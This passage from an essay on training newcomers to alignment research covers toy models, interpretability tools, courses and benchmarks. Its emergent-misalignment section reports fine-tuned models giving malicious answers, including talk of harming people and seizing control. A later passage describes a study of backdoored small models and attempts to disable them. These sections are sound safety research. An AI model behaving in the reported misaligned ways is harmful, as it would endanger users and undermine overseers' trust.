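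2. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B. This gives the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. A total above 113 needs no special treatment, because a full turn ends where it began.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

With only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and an answer off by one would score 0.998, so the two would be hard to tell apart. The network used five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added up their scores. If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

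Nanda and colleagues removed the waves they had found in the network to test whether it used them. Performance fell to chance without the five frequencies, and improved slightly when they kept those five and removed the other 95 per cent. They also tracked the rotation method through training and found that it had grown steadily long before the sudden jump in accuracy. The jump came when a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

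Nanda, Tom Lieberum and Jess Smith, three of the five authors, listed themselves as independent researchers, and the other two were at the University of California, Berkeley. The paper shows that important work in the field could come from people outside any laboratory. It doesn't show what a complete beginner can do, because Nanda had already worked on interpretability at Anthropic.

Much of the later work changes one part of the problem and tests whether the explanation still holds, which is also how Nanda tells beginners to choose their first projects. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replaces addition with other mathematical operations that combine two elements into a third. Its first author, Bilal Chughtai, wrote it with Chan and Nanda, and two years later was second author of the large review of open problems. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues at MIT changed the training settings and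 found that networks could learn a different method for the same sums. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* replaces the transformer with an older kind of network that reads its input step by step, and finds the rotation method there too.

Other variations proved harder. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), a group at the University of Tokyo studied other kinds of modular arithmetic. Some of these have no simple formula for the network to learn, so the group had to rely on indirect measures of its progress. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) uses sums of up to five numbers and finds that grokking becomes weaker as the sums get longer.

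There is still some disagreement about the original task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies found quite different numbers of frequencies in different kinds of network, and argues that a single, more abstract method underlies them all. Researchers kept working on this seemingly finished problem for more than two years, partly because every newcomer could check their claims against the same 12,769 sums.

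### Small models with a known fault

Researchers can also train a small language model to misbehave in a particular way and study the fault. They call this a model organism, after the flies and bacteria biologists experiment on. The most popular fault to study so far is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, by training it further on a small, specialised set of examples. In these examples, programming requests were answered with code that contained security holes. The model went on to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including talk of harming people and taking over the world. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not appear after training on secure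 code, or on insecure code that the user had requested as teaching material. The effect therefore depended on the context in which the model gave the insecure code, as well as on the code itself.

The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions are asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the widely quoted figure of 20 per cent misaligned answers comes from eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the figure was 6 per cent.

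GPT-4o was hard for newcomers to study because OpenAI let customers fine-tune it for a fee but not look inside it. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, early-career researchers working with Nanda, looked for the same fault in smaller models. They trained models on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports instead of the insecure code, and reproduced the effect in models with as few as half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Outside estimates put GPT-4o at around 200 billion. Soligo, Turner and colleagues later argued in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), published at ICLR, that a general tendency to misbehave is easier to train into a model than a fault confined to one subject.

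The small models and their datasets spread quickly. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) used them at the Lahore University of Management Sciences, far from the main safety laboratories. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model on each of the three datasets and collected 1,344 answers from each version to questions outside its training subject. Another language model scored the answers, and Haseeb and Tahir counted an answer as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

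They then looked for the cause using a form of activation patching, which swaps part of one model's internal activity for another's. They ranked 368 attention heads by how far each pushed the original model towards the fault, and three heads ranked in the top five for all three versions. Finally, they replaced the output of each version's top five heads with that of the same heads in the original model.

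| Training data | Misaligned answers, main test | Smaller test, before replacement | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 26.8% | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 34.5% | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 27.3% | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing five heads removed most of the misbehaviour in two versions but less than half of it in the medical one, so other parts of the network must also contribute. The smaller test used only nine prompts, with sixteen answers to each, and a different nine might have given noticeably different rates. The comparison with random heads is more convincing, because Haseeb and Tahir tried ten random sets for each version and every one did worse than the chosen five.

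Small models also let researchers catch mistakes with little compute. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, the good advice seemed to cure the misbehaviour. Forty examples reduced it sharply, and a second round of bad advice did not bring it back.

But the good answers in Rao and colleagues' data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, the bad advice corrupted the model again. A beginner could easily have published the first result, since every run finished without an error and the graphs looked clear. Rao and colleagues found the flaw by reading their data, and they were able to repeat the whole cycle.

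### The phage course

Biologists had tried something similar in the 1940s. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria, and they are about as simple as anything that reproduces. They also reproduce fast. Half an hour after one particle infects a cell, about 200 come out. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had moved into biology, thought phages were the best place to find out what a gene is. Hardly anyone agreed with him at first. The Italian biologist Salvador Luria recalled that when he met Delbrück at the end of 1940, they were "probably the only two people" studying phage from that point of view (quoted in the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs*, 1993).

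Few other researchers studied phages, and most of them used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so nobody could compare results. In 1944 Delbrück negotiated an agreement, which his colleagues called the phage treaty, to concentrate on seven phages, named T1 to T7, that all infect the same strain of *E. coli*. A newcomer could then repeat any published experiment and add to it.

The following summer he began teaching an annual course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. The course was meant for biochemists and physicists as well as biologists, and it ran for 26 years. Applicants to the first course had to pass a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, exponential functions and some calculus. They did not need to know any phage biology, because the course taught it.

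More than 400 people took the course. Of the about 130 who attended in its first ten years, at least 30 became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists. Seymour Benzer, a physicist who took it in 1948, later used T4, one of the seven treaty phages, to map the inside of a single gene. Gunther Stent, a chemist who took it the same summer, became a leading molecular biologist at Berkeley. In *Talking Science*, an account of the laboratory's oral history collection, Pollock (2004) credits the course with training many of the leaders of molecular genetics in the 1950s.

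A quarter is a high share for a summer course, but there is no comparison group. People who gave up part of a summer to learn about phages, and could pass Delbrück's test, were already interested and able. Leo Szilard, for example, was already a famous physicist when he attended in 1947. The National Academy of Sciences memoir concludes only that the course must at least have confirmed students' interest. Some people also entered the field without taking the course, including André Lwoff, a department head at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, who met Delbrück's group at a symposium in 1946 and later shared a Nobel Prize.

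The course also brought newcomers into a community of researchers. Delbrück organised phage meetings from 1947, the first with eight participants, and kept a laboratory at Caltech where many of the younger researchers spent time. The contribution of the seven phages therefore can't be separated from Delbrück's own.

Researchers studying emergent misalignment have come to share a test setup without formally agreeing on one. Haseeb and Tahir in Lahore, Rao and colleagues in the United States, and a group at the University of Chicago all used datasets from Turner and colleagues and included models from the Qwen2.5 family. Each group could therefore tell whether a surprising result came from its own method or from the model.

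Standard organisms also have a drawback. The seven treaty phages, T1 to T7, all kill the cells they infect, so researchers who had agreed to study only these were poorly placed to find out whether other phages can lie dormant inside a bacterium for generations. Delbrück long doubted that this condition, called lysogeny, was real. Lwoff began working on it in about 1949, with a different phage and a different bacterium, and showed that it was.

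### Phage hunting for first-year students

SEA-PHAGES, run from the United States since 2008, uses phages to teach far more people and measures the result more carefully. It gives undergraduates a two-term research project in place of the usual introductory laboratory course. In the first term, each student collects soil, extracts a phage from it and purifies the phage's DNA. In the second, the class marks out the genes in the genomes of some of these phages.

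The students make real discoveries, because phages are so varied that a spoonful of compost will probably contain one that nobody has described. The techniques are simple enough that students don't need to be selected at all, according to *Wildy Prize Lecture, 2020–2021*. By 2017 students had isolated about 10,000 phages and sequenced about 1,400, a substantial share of all those known. More than 35,000 students have now taken part, according to *Publishing student-led discoveries in genetics*.

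*An inclusive Research Education Community (iREC)* (Hanauer, Graham and colleagues, 2017) compared SEA-PHAGES students with students in traditional laboratory courses, using 2,850 students at 67 institutions. The students filled in a questionnaire on six attitudes that earlier research had linked with staying in science, such as feeling that the project was theirs and thinking of themselves as scientists. Because the researchers could not assign students to courses at random, they matched students from the two groups on academic record, family background and other characteristics.

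The SEA-PHAGES students scored clearly higher on five of the six measures, and the two groups were about equal on the sixth, confidence in their own scientific ability. Since keen students may have chosen the research course, Hanauer and colleagues also compared only those who said they fully intended to stay in science, and found similar gaps. Over the next three terms, SEA-PHAGES students took more science courses than the others.

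This is better evidence than exists for any toy model in alignment, because it includes people who did something else. But matching can't remove differences that nobody recorded, and several of the questions concern things that a research project provides almost by definition, such as a sense of ownership. The course counts are harder to dismiss, but they cover only three terms, and Hanauer and colleagues did not know whether the programme affected anyone's career.

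*Assessment of Course-Based Research Modules Based on Faculty Research in Introductory Biology* looked at shorter projects based on the research of local teaching staff. Students in these projects scored about as high as SEA-PHAGES students on seeing themselves as scientists, but lower on project ownership and networking (talking about the work with other people). The comparison is rough because the students came from different institutions, but it suggests that a few weeks of real research may be enough to change how students see themselves, while attachment to a project takes longer.

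Two features of SEA-PHAGES would be hard to copy in alignment. First, even inexperienced students usually find something new when they purify a phage from a fresh soil sample, whereas repeated explanations of modular addition mostly confirm earlier ones. Second, SEA-PHAGES has a central staff that writes the protocols, trains the teachers, stores the phages and checks the sequences, at about $500 per student in 2017, while Nanda's problem tracker relied on volunteers to fill in a spreadsheet.

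### Whether small results carry over

The main objection to all this work is that its purpose is to understand large models, and a result from a small one may not apply to them. People who build toy models often raise this objection themselves. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that their pentagons were partly a product of the toy model. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* acknowledges that it remains hard to explain how large language models do modular addition.

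Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models on the same kind of insecure code, twice each. Only two of the open models showed the effect both times, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Someone who had tried the original experiment on a small open model would probably not have seen the effect and might have concluded that it didn't exist.

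Small models do show the fault when trained on bad advice, but it may differ somewhat from the fault that insecure code produces. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) looked for a "misalignment direction", a pattern of internal activity that separates misaligned answers from ordinary ones. Earlier researchers had found nearly the same direction in models trained on different kinds of bad advice and hoped that it was universal. In one 32-billion-parameter model, the directions from bad medical and financial advice were similar, scoring 0.77 on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, but the directions from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated, scoring −0.04.

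When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model, the medical model behaved worse. They also rewrote some of the datasets, turning advice into code and code into advice while keeping the content, which cut the misalignment rate by about half on average. A safeguard developed on the convenient advice datasets could therefore fail on insecure code, where researchers first found the problem.

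To make sure they are studying a fault that matters, researchers usually start with one already seen in a large model, shrink it enough to study carefully, and then take the findings back to the large model. Work on emergent misalignment followed this path, and researchers working with large models kept checking that it was not peculiar to one setting. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it under a range of conditions, including in models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer. This evidence shows that the fault matters, but not that the small version has the same cause, which researchers still have to test each time.

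An idea from a toy model can carry over to real models even when the details do not. If networks store features in overlapping directions, as the superposition model suggests, then a tool that separates those directions, such as a sparse autoencoder, should find recognisable features in a real language model. Wang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on fine-tuned models and found features resembling a misaligned character, which they could turn up or down to change how the model behaved. This work did not depend on the pentagons seen in the toy model. Sparse autoencoders have disappointed researchers in other uses, as Nanda's team reported in 2025, so the toy model pointed to a useful method but did not show how widely it would work.

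Researchers can also use a toy model to test methods, whether or not it resembles anything larger. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) proposes a new way to measure how many features a network has packed into its dimensions. Researchers can check the result against the true number in a toy model, because the experimenter put the features in, but they have no such number for a real language model. A measure that gets the toy model wrong is unlikely to be right elsewhere, though one that passes may still fail on a larger network.

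In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 16 models with at most eight billion parameters. Each model had a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. They tried to switch the backdoors off using six questions that Anthropic had published for building a backdoor detector, but this worked no better than pushing the models' activity in random directions. Anthropic had proposed the questions for detection rather than removal, and larger models might respond differently. Still, the result is a reason to test the method before relying on it.

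Phage research is the most encouraging precedent. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase used the phage T2 to show that a phage's DNA, not its protein, carries its genes into the cell, and DNA turned out to do the same job in people. The result could be expected to carry over because all living things inherited their genetic machinery from common ancestors. Large and small transformers share a design and a training method, which is some reason to expect common mechanisms, but a weaker one. The networks that learned modular addition shared these too, and a change of training settings was enough to make them learn a different way to add.

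## Shared code and coding exercises

Most experiments on small models begin with the same steps: loading a trained network, recording the numbers inside it as it processes a text, changing some of them and measuring the effect on the output. Ordinary machine-learning software makes it easy to train or use a model but has few tools for looking inside one. Shared libraries provide those tools, and coding exercises teach newcomers how to use them.

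### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching is a standard way to find which part of a network carries a particular piece of information. Haseeb and Tahir used a form of it to find the attention heads behind their models' misbehaviour. A simpler example uses GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 that runs on a laptop.

A language model given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", it should continue with "John". Researchers call the first version the clean prompt and the second the corrupted prompt. The model gives every possible next word a number, called a logit, which is higher for more likely words. The score in this experiment is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John".

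1. The newcomer runs the clean prompt and stores the values at every point inside the model. Suppose the score is 3.
2. They run the corrupted prompt without interfering. Suppose the score is −1.
3. They run the corrupted prompt again, but this time they choose one point, such as the input to the seventh layer at the word that changed, and put back the value stored from the clean run. Suppose the score is now 2.
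4. They work out how much of the lost score came back:

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 − (−1)) / (3 − (−1)) = 3/4 = 75%

Restoring one value brought back three-quarters of the difference between the two prompts, so most of the information about who gave the drink is still at that word at that stage. The prompt has 14 tokens (here, words and a comma) and the model has 12 layers, so repeating step 3 for every combination takes 168 short runs. Together, the runs map how the information travels from the changed word to the end of the sentence, where the model chooses a name.

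Parts of the map have known answers. Restoring the changed word's original value before the first layer must recover 100 per cent, because this recreates the clean prompt. Restoring the value at any earlier word must recover nothing, because GPT-2 reads from left to right and those values are the same in both runs. A beginner who sees anything else has made a mistake in the code. For example, they may have swapped in a name that the model splits into two tokens, which shifts every later word by one place without an error message.

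The percentages are easy to overinterpret. A high percentage means that restoring the value is enough to recover the answer, but the model might also produce the answer without it, since several places can hold the same information. For the same reason, the percentages for different places need not add up to 100.

TransformerLens, the library Nanda wrote for this kind of work, reduces the first three steps to a few lines of code. One command runs the model and stores its internal values, and another runs it with a value replaced. Without the library, the newcomer would have to find each value in the model's own code, where names and layout differ between models, and write functions to intercept it. Nobody seems to have measured how much time this saves, but *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the field's tools, still treats TransformerLens as a key tool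 for such experiments.

### From one researcher's tool to shared infrastructure

Anthropic's interpretability team had an internal tool called Garcon for examining models. After Nanda left the team to do independent research, he found the public software extremely frustrating. In 2022 he wrote his own library, TransformerLens, which let people outside Anthropic do work that had previously required a job there. The library's introduction credits Garcon with inspiring its main features.

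Nanda later stopped maintaining the library. Bryce Meyer, a software engineer with nearly 15 years' experience, recounts in *TransformerLens 2.0* that he took over part-time in 2024 after Joseph Bloom, an interpretability researcher, asked him to. Meyer introduced a former colleague, Jonah Larson, who became the main maintainer in February 2026.

Small grants have paid for some of this work. In 2025 Meyer asked for $10,000 to work on the library for two months, plus $3,000 for a programmer he was mentoring, according to *TransformerLens Bridge Funding*, a page on the small-grants site Manifund. Nanda funded the two months. A commenter on the page, Sheikh Abdur Raheem Ali, counted more than 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from Meta, Apollo Research and Redwood Research.

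That count includes abandoned projects and course exercises but leaves out private code. There is no comparable count of papers. The library's gallery lists eight pieces of research, all from 2023, and Nanda is an author of five. The gallery is only a selection, and it mostly shows how closely the library's early use was tied to its creator.

Until 2026, the maintainers of TransformerLens had to rewrite each type of model inside the library. This let an experiment written for one model run on another, but new models arrived late and the rewritten versions could give slightly different numbers from the originals. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) describes the replacement, which leaves the original model intact and adds a common set of names on top. The library went from about two dozen families of models to 48 types and about 9,000 individual models.

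The change also affects anyone learning from older tutorials. The library used to simplify a model's weights when loading it, but no longer does so by default. A newcomer who follows a 2023 tutorial but loads the model the new way may see internal values that differ from the tutorial's, unless they turn on a compatibility mode.

Other tools have joined TransformerLens:

| Tool | What a newcomer can do with it |
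|---|---|
| NNsight | Change a model's internal values using ordinary PyTorch code (PyTorch is the most common machine-learning library) |
| nnterp | Use NNsight with the same names for every model |
| SAELens | Train and study sparse autoencoders |
| Neuronpedia | Look through a model's features on a website |
| Inspect | Write and run tests of how a model behaves |
| Petri | Have one AI model question another and look for bad behaviour |

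TransformerLens normally runs on the user's own machine, which limits the size of model a newcomer can study. *eDIF* (2025) describes this as a significant barrier to work on the largest models. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) addresses it by letting researchers write an experiment on their own computer and run it on a large model already loaded on a shared cluster.

Dumas (2025) explains in *nnterp* that before TransformerLens 3.0, researchers had to choose between TransformerLens, which used consistent names but altered the models, and NNsight, which kept the original models but lacked consistent names. His library provides consistent names for the original models. He built it for other newcomers while he was a trainee at MATS, a mentored programme.

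Inspect comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic released Petri in October 2025. Both tools are for people who test models from the outside and may never need to examine their internals.

Newcomers now have to work out which of the many tools to learn. *Interpreto* (2025) lists ten libraries for mechanistic interpretability alone, and Neuronpedia (2026) launched a public directory because the field's tools and papers had become hard to find.

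### A curriculum that became a course

A library doesn't teach people how to use its tools. In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, ran two three-week bootcamps, called MLAB, in which participants learned machine learning by programming its main components themselves. Redwood doesn't seem to have published what participants did afterwards, but one wrote in a comment on ARENA's report on its 2023 course that they had quit their job after the second bootcamp to work on alignment full-time.

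ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, drew on Redwood's material and on a deep-learning curriculum by the researcher Jacob Hilton. Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote much of the interpretability material around TransformerLens. The exercises are free online. A typical one explains an idea, gives the learner a program with a piece missing, and provides tests and a worked solution. In one early exercise, learners write GPT-2 from scratch.

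ARENA also teaches the material in person in London. The course has an optional week on neural networks, then a week each on interpretability, reinforcement learning and testing language models, and a final week for a small project. Participants work in pairs, and teaching assistants help pairs who get stuck.

| Course | Applications | Participants | Self-rated interpretability skill, before and after (out of 10) | Estimated weeks to learn the material alone | Confirmed full-time safety jobs at the end |
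|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA 4.0, autumn 2024 | About 350 | 33 | Not comparable | 10.2 | 4 |
| ARENA 5.0, spring 2025 | About 350 | 28 | 3.4 → 6.1 | 9.3 | 8, most of them held before the course |
| ARENA 6.0, autumn 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 3.7 → 6.1 | 10.8 | 4, including any continuing jobs |
| ARENA 7.0, winter 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 9.4 | None reported |
| ARENA 8.0, summer 2026 | 571 | 26 | 3.7 → 6.4 | 9.6 | 6, all held before the course |

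ARENA made 30 offers for its summer 2026 course. Of those offered a place, 27 started and 26 finished. Twelve of the 26 had or were working towards a doctorate, and eight had worked or done research in AI safety. ARENA states that it is not a true entry-level programme, so its results are weak evidence about complete beginners.

All 26 participants answered surveys before the course and on its last day, so no replies were missing. But they were rating their own skill. Someone who learns a lot may also discover how much more there is to know, and so give a modest score at the end. Someone who was too modest at the start will seem to have improved more than they did. When ARENA asked about this, most of the 2026 participants thought their first answers had been roughly right, although a significant minority thought they had underestimated themselves.

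Questions about particular tasks are a little more informative. Average confidence in building a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2, and in identifying a circuit from 4.3 to 7.9. Yet some participants reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material in the time available. A short practical test at the start and end of the course would be more informative than any of these ratings. In their report on the 2023 course, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted measures that did not depend on participants' self-reports, but ARENA's later reports still use self-reported measures.

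The figure of 9.6 weeks is the sum of participants' estimates of how long the material from the four taught weeks would take to learn by private study: 2.6 weeks for neural networks, 2.4 for interpretability, 3.3 for reinforcement learning and 1.3 for testing models. By those estimates, the course teaches the material about 2.4 times as fast as private study. The first two parts would take about five weeks of private study, slightly more than the month that Nanda's guide allows for the basics.

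Nobody has checked these estimates against people who studied alone, and many of them would probably never finish. One participant thought the speed mattered less than the fact that the course "provided the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

### Six jobs that came before the course

Six of the 26 participants had confirmed jobs at the end of the five-week course, but all six had their offers before it began, so it cannot have helped them get hired. It may have helped them do the work better. ARENA reported in 2025 that people with offers in hand had come largely to prepare for their new roles.

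The better evidence for the summer 2026 course comes from six other participants, who were being considered for jobs when it ended. Two of them said this was a direct result of being at ARENA or in its shared office. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", although neither had a job yet. The course had therefore produced no confirmed jobs by its last day. Another eight participants were applying for safety roles and five planned to, but this is evidence of their intentions more than of the course's effect.

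A survey on the last day of a course is too early to settle the question. In 2023 O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants again after about six months, and mentioned that one had already joined OpenAI's team for testing dangerous capabilities. ARENA does not seem to have published the results, and its reports on the five courses from 2024 to 2026 don't cover what participants did after each course ended.

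Individual success stories are also hard to interpret. Liza Tennant took the course in spring 2025 and was a researcher at Google DeepMind by that autumn, but she was already expert enough in reinforcement learning to give her fellow participants a guest lecture on it.

ARENA's material has probably influenced what newcomers work on. O'Rourke and McDougall thought that interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because it had so much teaching material.

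ARENA has since tried to correct the imbalance. In early 2026 McDougall added a chapter with five sets of exercises on topics such as emergent misalignment and models' written reasoning, and ARENA added material on AI control. Its staff warn that techniques can become obsolete within months, and they hoped to hire someone full-time to keep the exercises current.

### The same exercises on Saturdays

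ARENA runs for five weeks in London, and few people can leave a job or a family for that long. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches parts of ARENA's curriculum on 14 Saturdays, so participants can keep their jobs or studies. It first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025, with a teaching assistant who joined remotely. TARA chose 21 of 46 applicants based on their written applications, without interviews, and 19 finished.

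The people who finished TARA put their chance of completing the ARENA curriculum alone at 41.8 per cent on average, and nine of them put it at 30 per cent or less. TARA's completion rate was 90 per cent, which suggests that a timetable and a partner make a large difference. The comparison somewhat overstates the programme's benefit, because TARA leaves out reinforcement learning and the two people who dropped out weren't asked for an estimate. Participants also paid a deposit of 150 Australian dollars, refundable only if they finished, and that alone may have kept some of them going.

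TARA has followed its graduates for longer than ARENA has. TARA reports that after six months, 29 per cent had won places on further competitive fellowships, 29 per cent had moved into AI safety roles, and two pieces of work from the project phase had been published. It does not give the number of people behind the percentages. *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* reports that after a year, nine of the 15 graduates TARA could track had a fellowship or a safety role. The share among all 19 graduates is between 47 and 68 per cent, depending on what happened to the four TARA could not track. Some of the nine may only have moved on to more training.

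No one seems to have tracked what later happened to the 25 applicants TARA rejected, although the selection was light and some of them were probably much like those it accepted.

TARA's pilot was also cheap, at 899 Australian dollars (about £430) per participant. Volunteers did much of the work and the venues were free, and TARA's organisers warn in *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* that the usual cost would be much higher. ARENA pays for travel and accommodation in London. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) records a grant of £817,200 to ARENA. If the grant paid for the three courses from spring 2025 to early 2026, it comes to a little under £10,000 for each of their 84 participants, though some of the money may have gone on writing exercises that anyone can use.

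Because most of TARA's costs are fixed, adding a participant to an existing group cost only about 380 Australian dollars. The programme grew to about 75 participants in six cities in its first round of 2026, according to *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*. It could grow this quickly partly because ARENA had already written the curriculum.

### Chip design for beginners

Electronics has a well-known precedent for this. In the mid-1970s, almost all computer chip designers worked for chip manufacturers. Each production line had its own long list of rules about how thin wires could be and how close together they could run, and designers learned the rules from engineers at their company.

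Carver Mead, a physicist and engineer at the California Institute of Technology, and Lynn Conway, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, replaced those lists with a few simple rules. They expressed every distance as a multiple of one unit, λ (lambda). For example, some wires had to be at least 2λ wide, and metal wires at least 3λ. When a factory learned to make smaller features, the designer could keep the same drawing and reduce λ. The rules wasted some space on the chip because they had to work on many production lines. Early versions of TransformerLens similarly gave up some accuracy so that one experiment would run on many models.

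Mead and Conway put the method into a textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems*, and circulated drafts before its publication. In autumn 1978 Conway taught it to about 30 students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The students spent half the term learning and half designing their own chips. Her colleagues at Xerox combined the designs onto a shared wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, and Hewlett-Packard made them. The students had their finished chips about six weeks after the deadline.

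Conway then wrote a guide for other teachers. In autumn 1979 about a dozen universities ran the course and sent their designs to Xerox over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. About 120 people, many of them students designing a chip for the first time, contributed 82 designs and received their chips within about a month. Another run the next spring included roughly twice as many designs. The US defence research agency DARPA then paid for a permanent service, MOSIS, which had delivered more than 60,000 designs by the end of 2016.

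These figures count finished chips, some of which did not work. But the shared service's effect on whether students could get chips made is much clearer than anything in ARENA's surveys. A student in 1977 had almost no way to get a chip made, so nearly all of the 82 designs would have stayed on paper without the service. Its effect on careers is harder to judge, since the chip industry was growing fast and hiring anyway. The best-known design from the 1979 run was an early version of the graphics chip on which Jim Clark founded Silicon Graphics, but Clark was already a professor at Stanford.

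Alignment now has rough equivalents of most of what Mead and Conway provided. TransformerLens gives different models a common set of names, ARENA supplies the textbook and teaching materials, and NNsight's remote service lets users share the cost of large models, much as chip designers shared the cost of manufacturing a wafer. But newcomers to alignment lack a finished object to test. A chip design student could connect a chip to a power supply and see whether it worked as designed. ARENA participants finish with a week-long project, and ARENA does not report how many of those projects produced results that others used. The closest figure comes from TARA, whose 19 graduates produced two published pieces of work.

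### After coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write, run and correct programs with little supervision. Since 2025, they have become able to do much of the work that starter code was meant to save. A newcomer can describe the experiment with Mary and John to an agent in two sentences and get the full map a few minutes later. If TransformerLens doesn't support a model, an agent can write code to intercept the model's values directly.

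This makes a shared library less necessary, but it is still useful. An agent's own version may put a value back at the wrong word and still produce a convincing map. The maintainers of TransformerLens test each supported type of model against the original, and hundreds of other projects have used the same commands. When two groups using the library disagree, they can also be fairly confident that a difference in their basic tools isn't the cause.

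The maintainers are adapting the library to agents. Larson is building a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to draft code to support new types of model, which used to be the slowest part of the work. Other people have packaged instructions, such as skills.sh's *transformer-lens-interpretability*, for agents that use the library.

Exercises, unlike shared code, are meant to teach the person who does them. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, working with Anthropic, tested how AI assistance affects this learning in a randomised trial published in January 2026. They asked 52 programmers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library they had not used before, and gave half of them an AI assistant. The assisted group finished only slightly faster, and the difference could have been chance. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the assisted group scored about 50 per cent, compared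 with 67 per cent for those who had written the code themselves. The widest gap was on questions about finding errors. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who let it write the code. The trial was a single short session with a chat assistant rather than an agent, but the situation was close to that of a newcomer learning TransformerLens.

In autumn 2024, ARENA's participants estimated that learning the material alone would take a total of 10.2 weeks. In summer 2026 the estimate was 9.6 weeks, hardly a change, though it might have fallen further if AI help had made learning alone much quicker. The estimate for interpretability did fall, from 3.5 weeks in autumn 2025 to 2.4 the following summer, but the one for neural networks rose from 1.6 to 2.6 between the two courses in 2026. These are guesses by different groups of people, so they could easily fail to show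 a real effect. They also fit the view that people learning alone mostly lack a reason to keep going, which an AI assistant does not obviously supply.

When ARENA asked its summer 2026 participants what else they would like to learn, working with coding agents was among the most frequent requests. In the current exercises, learners fill in missing code. To teach work with agents, a teacher could instead hand out a patching program written by an agent, with the replacement one word out of place, and ask what is wrong with the map it produces. A learner who knows that restoring the changed word before the first layer must recover 100 per cent would find the fault quickly.

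## Benchmarks and shared tasks

Most research questions have no built-in check like the 100 per cent on an activation-patching map. Someone who finishes a problem from Nanda's list may need an experienced researcher to tell them whether the explanation is right, and few experienced researchers have time to read work by strangers. With a benchmark, a student with no contacts in the field can train a model, run the test and see within hours whether a new method beats the best published one.

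### Speech recognition and the common task method

In the 1970s DARPA lost faith in speech recognition. Critics such as John Pierce of Bell Laboratories had accused the field of relying on impressive demonstrations that taught nobody anything. When Charles Wayne, a DARPA programme manager, resumed funding in the mid-1980s, he needed a way to show that the money was producing progress.

Wayne had every group work on the same task with the same data. According to *Emerging trends*, a tribute to him, the organisers published the training data and the scoring software at the start and held back the test data for periodic public evaluations. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, wrote and maintained the software.

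The usual score in speech recognition is the word error rate, the number of mistakes divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "the cat sat on the mat" and the program writes "the cat sat on a mat today", it has replaced one word and added another, so the rate is 2/6, or 33 per cent. People can work this out without understanding the program or trusting the person who wrote it.

The linguist Mark Liberman calls this arrangement the common task method. The statistician David Donoho (2017), in *50 Years of Data Science*, credits it with much of the success of machine learning and lists three ingredients:

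- a public set of training examples with the right answers attached;
- competitors who all try to predict the answers from the same data;
- a referee who runs each entry on hidden test data and reports the score automatically.

The test data must stay hidden because a program can memorise answers it has seen. Automatic scoring also let people work by trying a small change, keeping it if the score on their practice data rose, and then trying another.

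Shared data and metrics "lower barriers to entry", according to *Reproducible Research and the Common Task Method*, the Simons Foundation's announcement of a lecture by Liberman. *Emerging trends* gives this some support, reporting that many research groups joined the evaluations without DARPA money because taking part had become so valuable. But groups that could fund themselves probably already had staff and equipment, so their participation is weak evidence that shared tasks help beginners.

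### DeepMind's first protein contest

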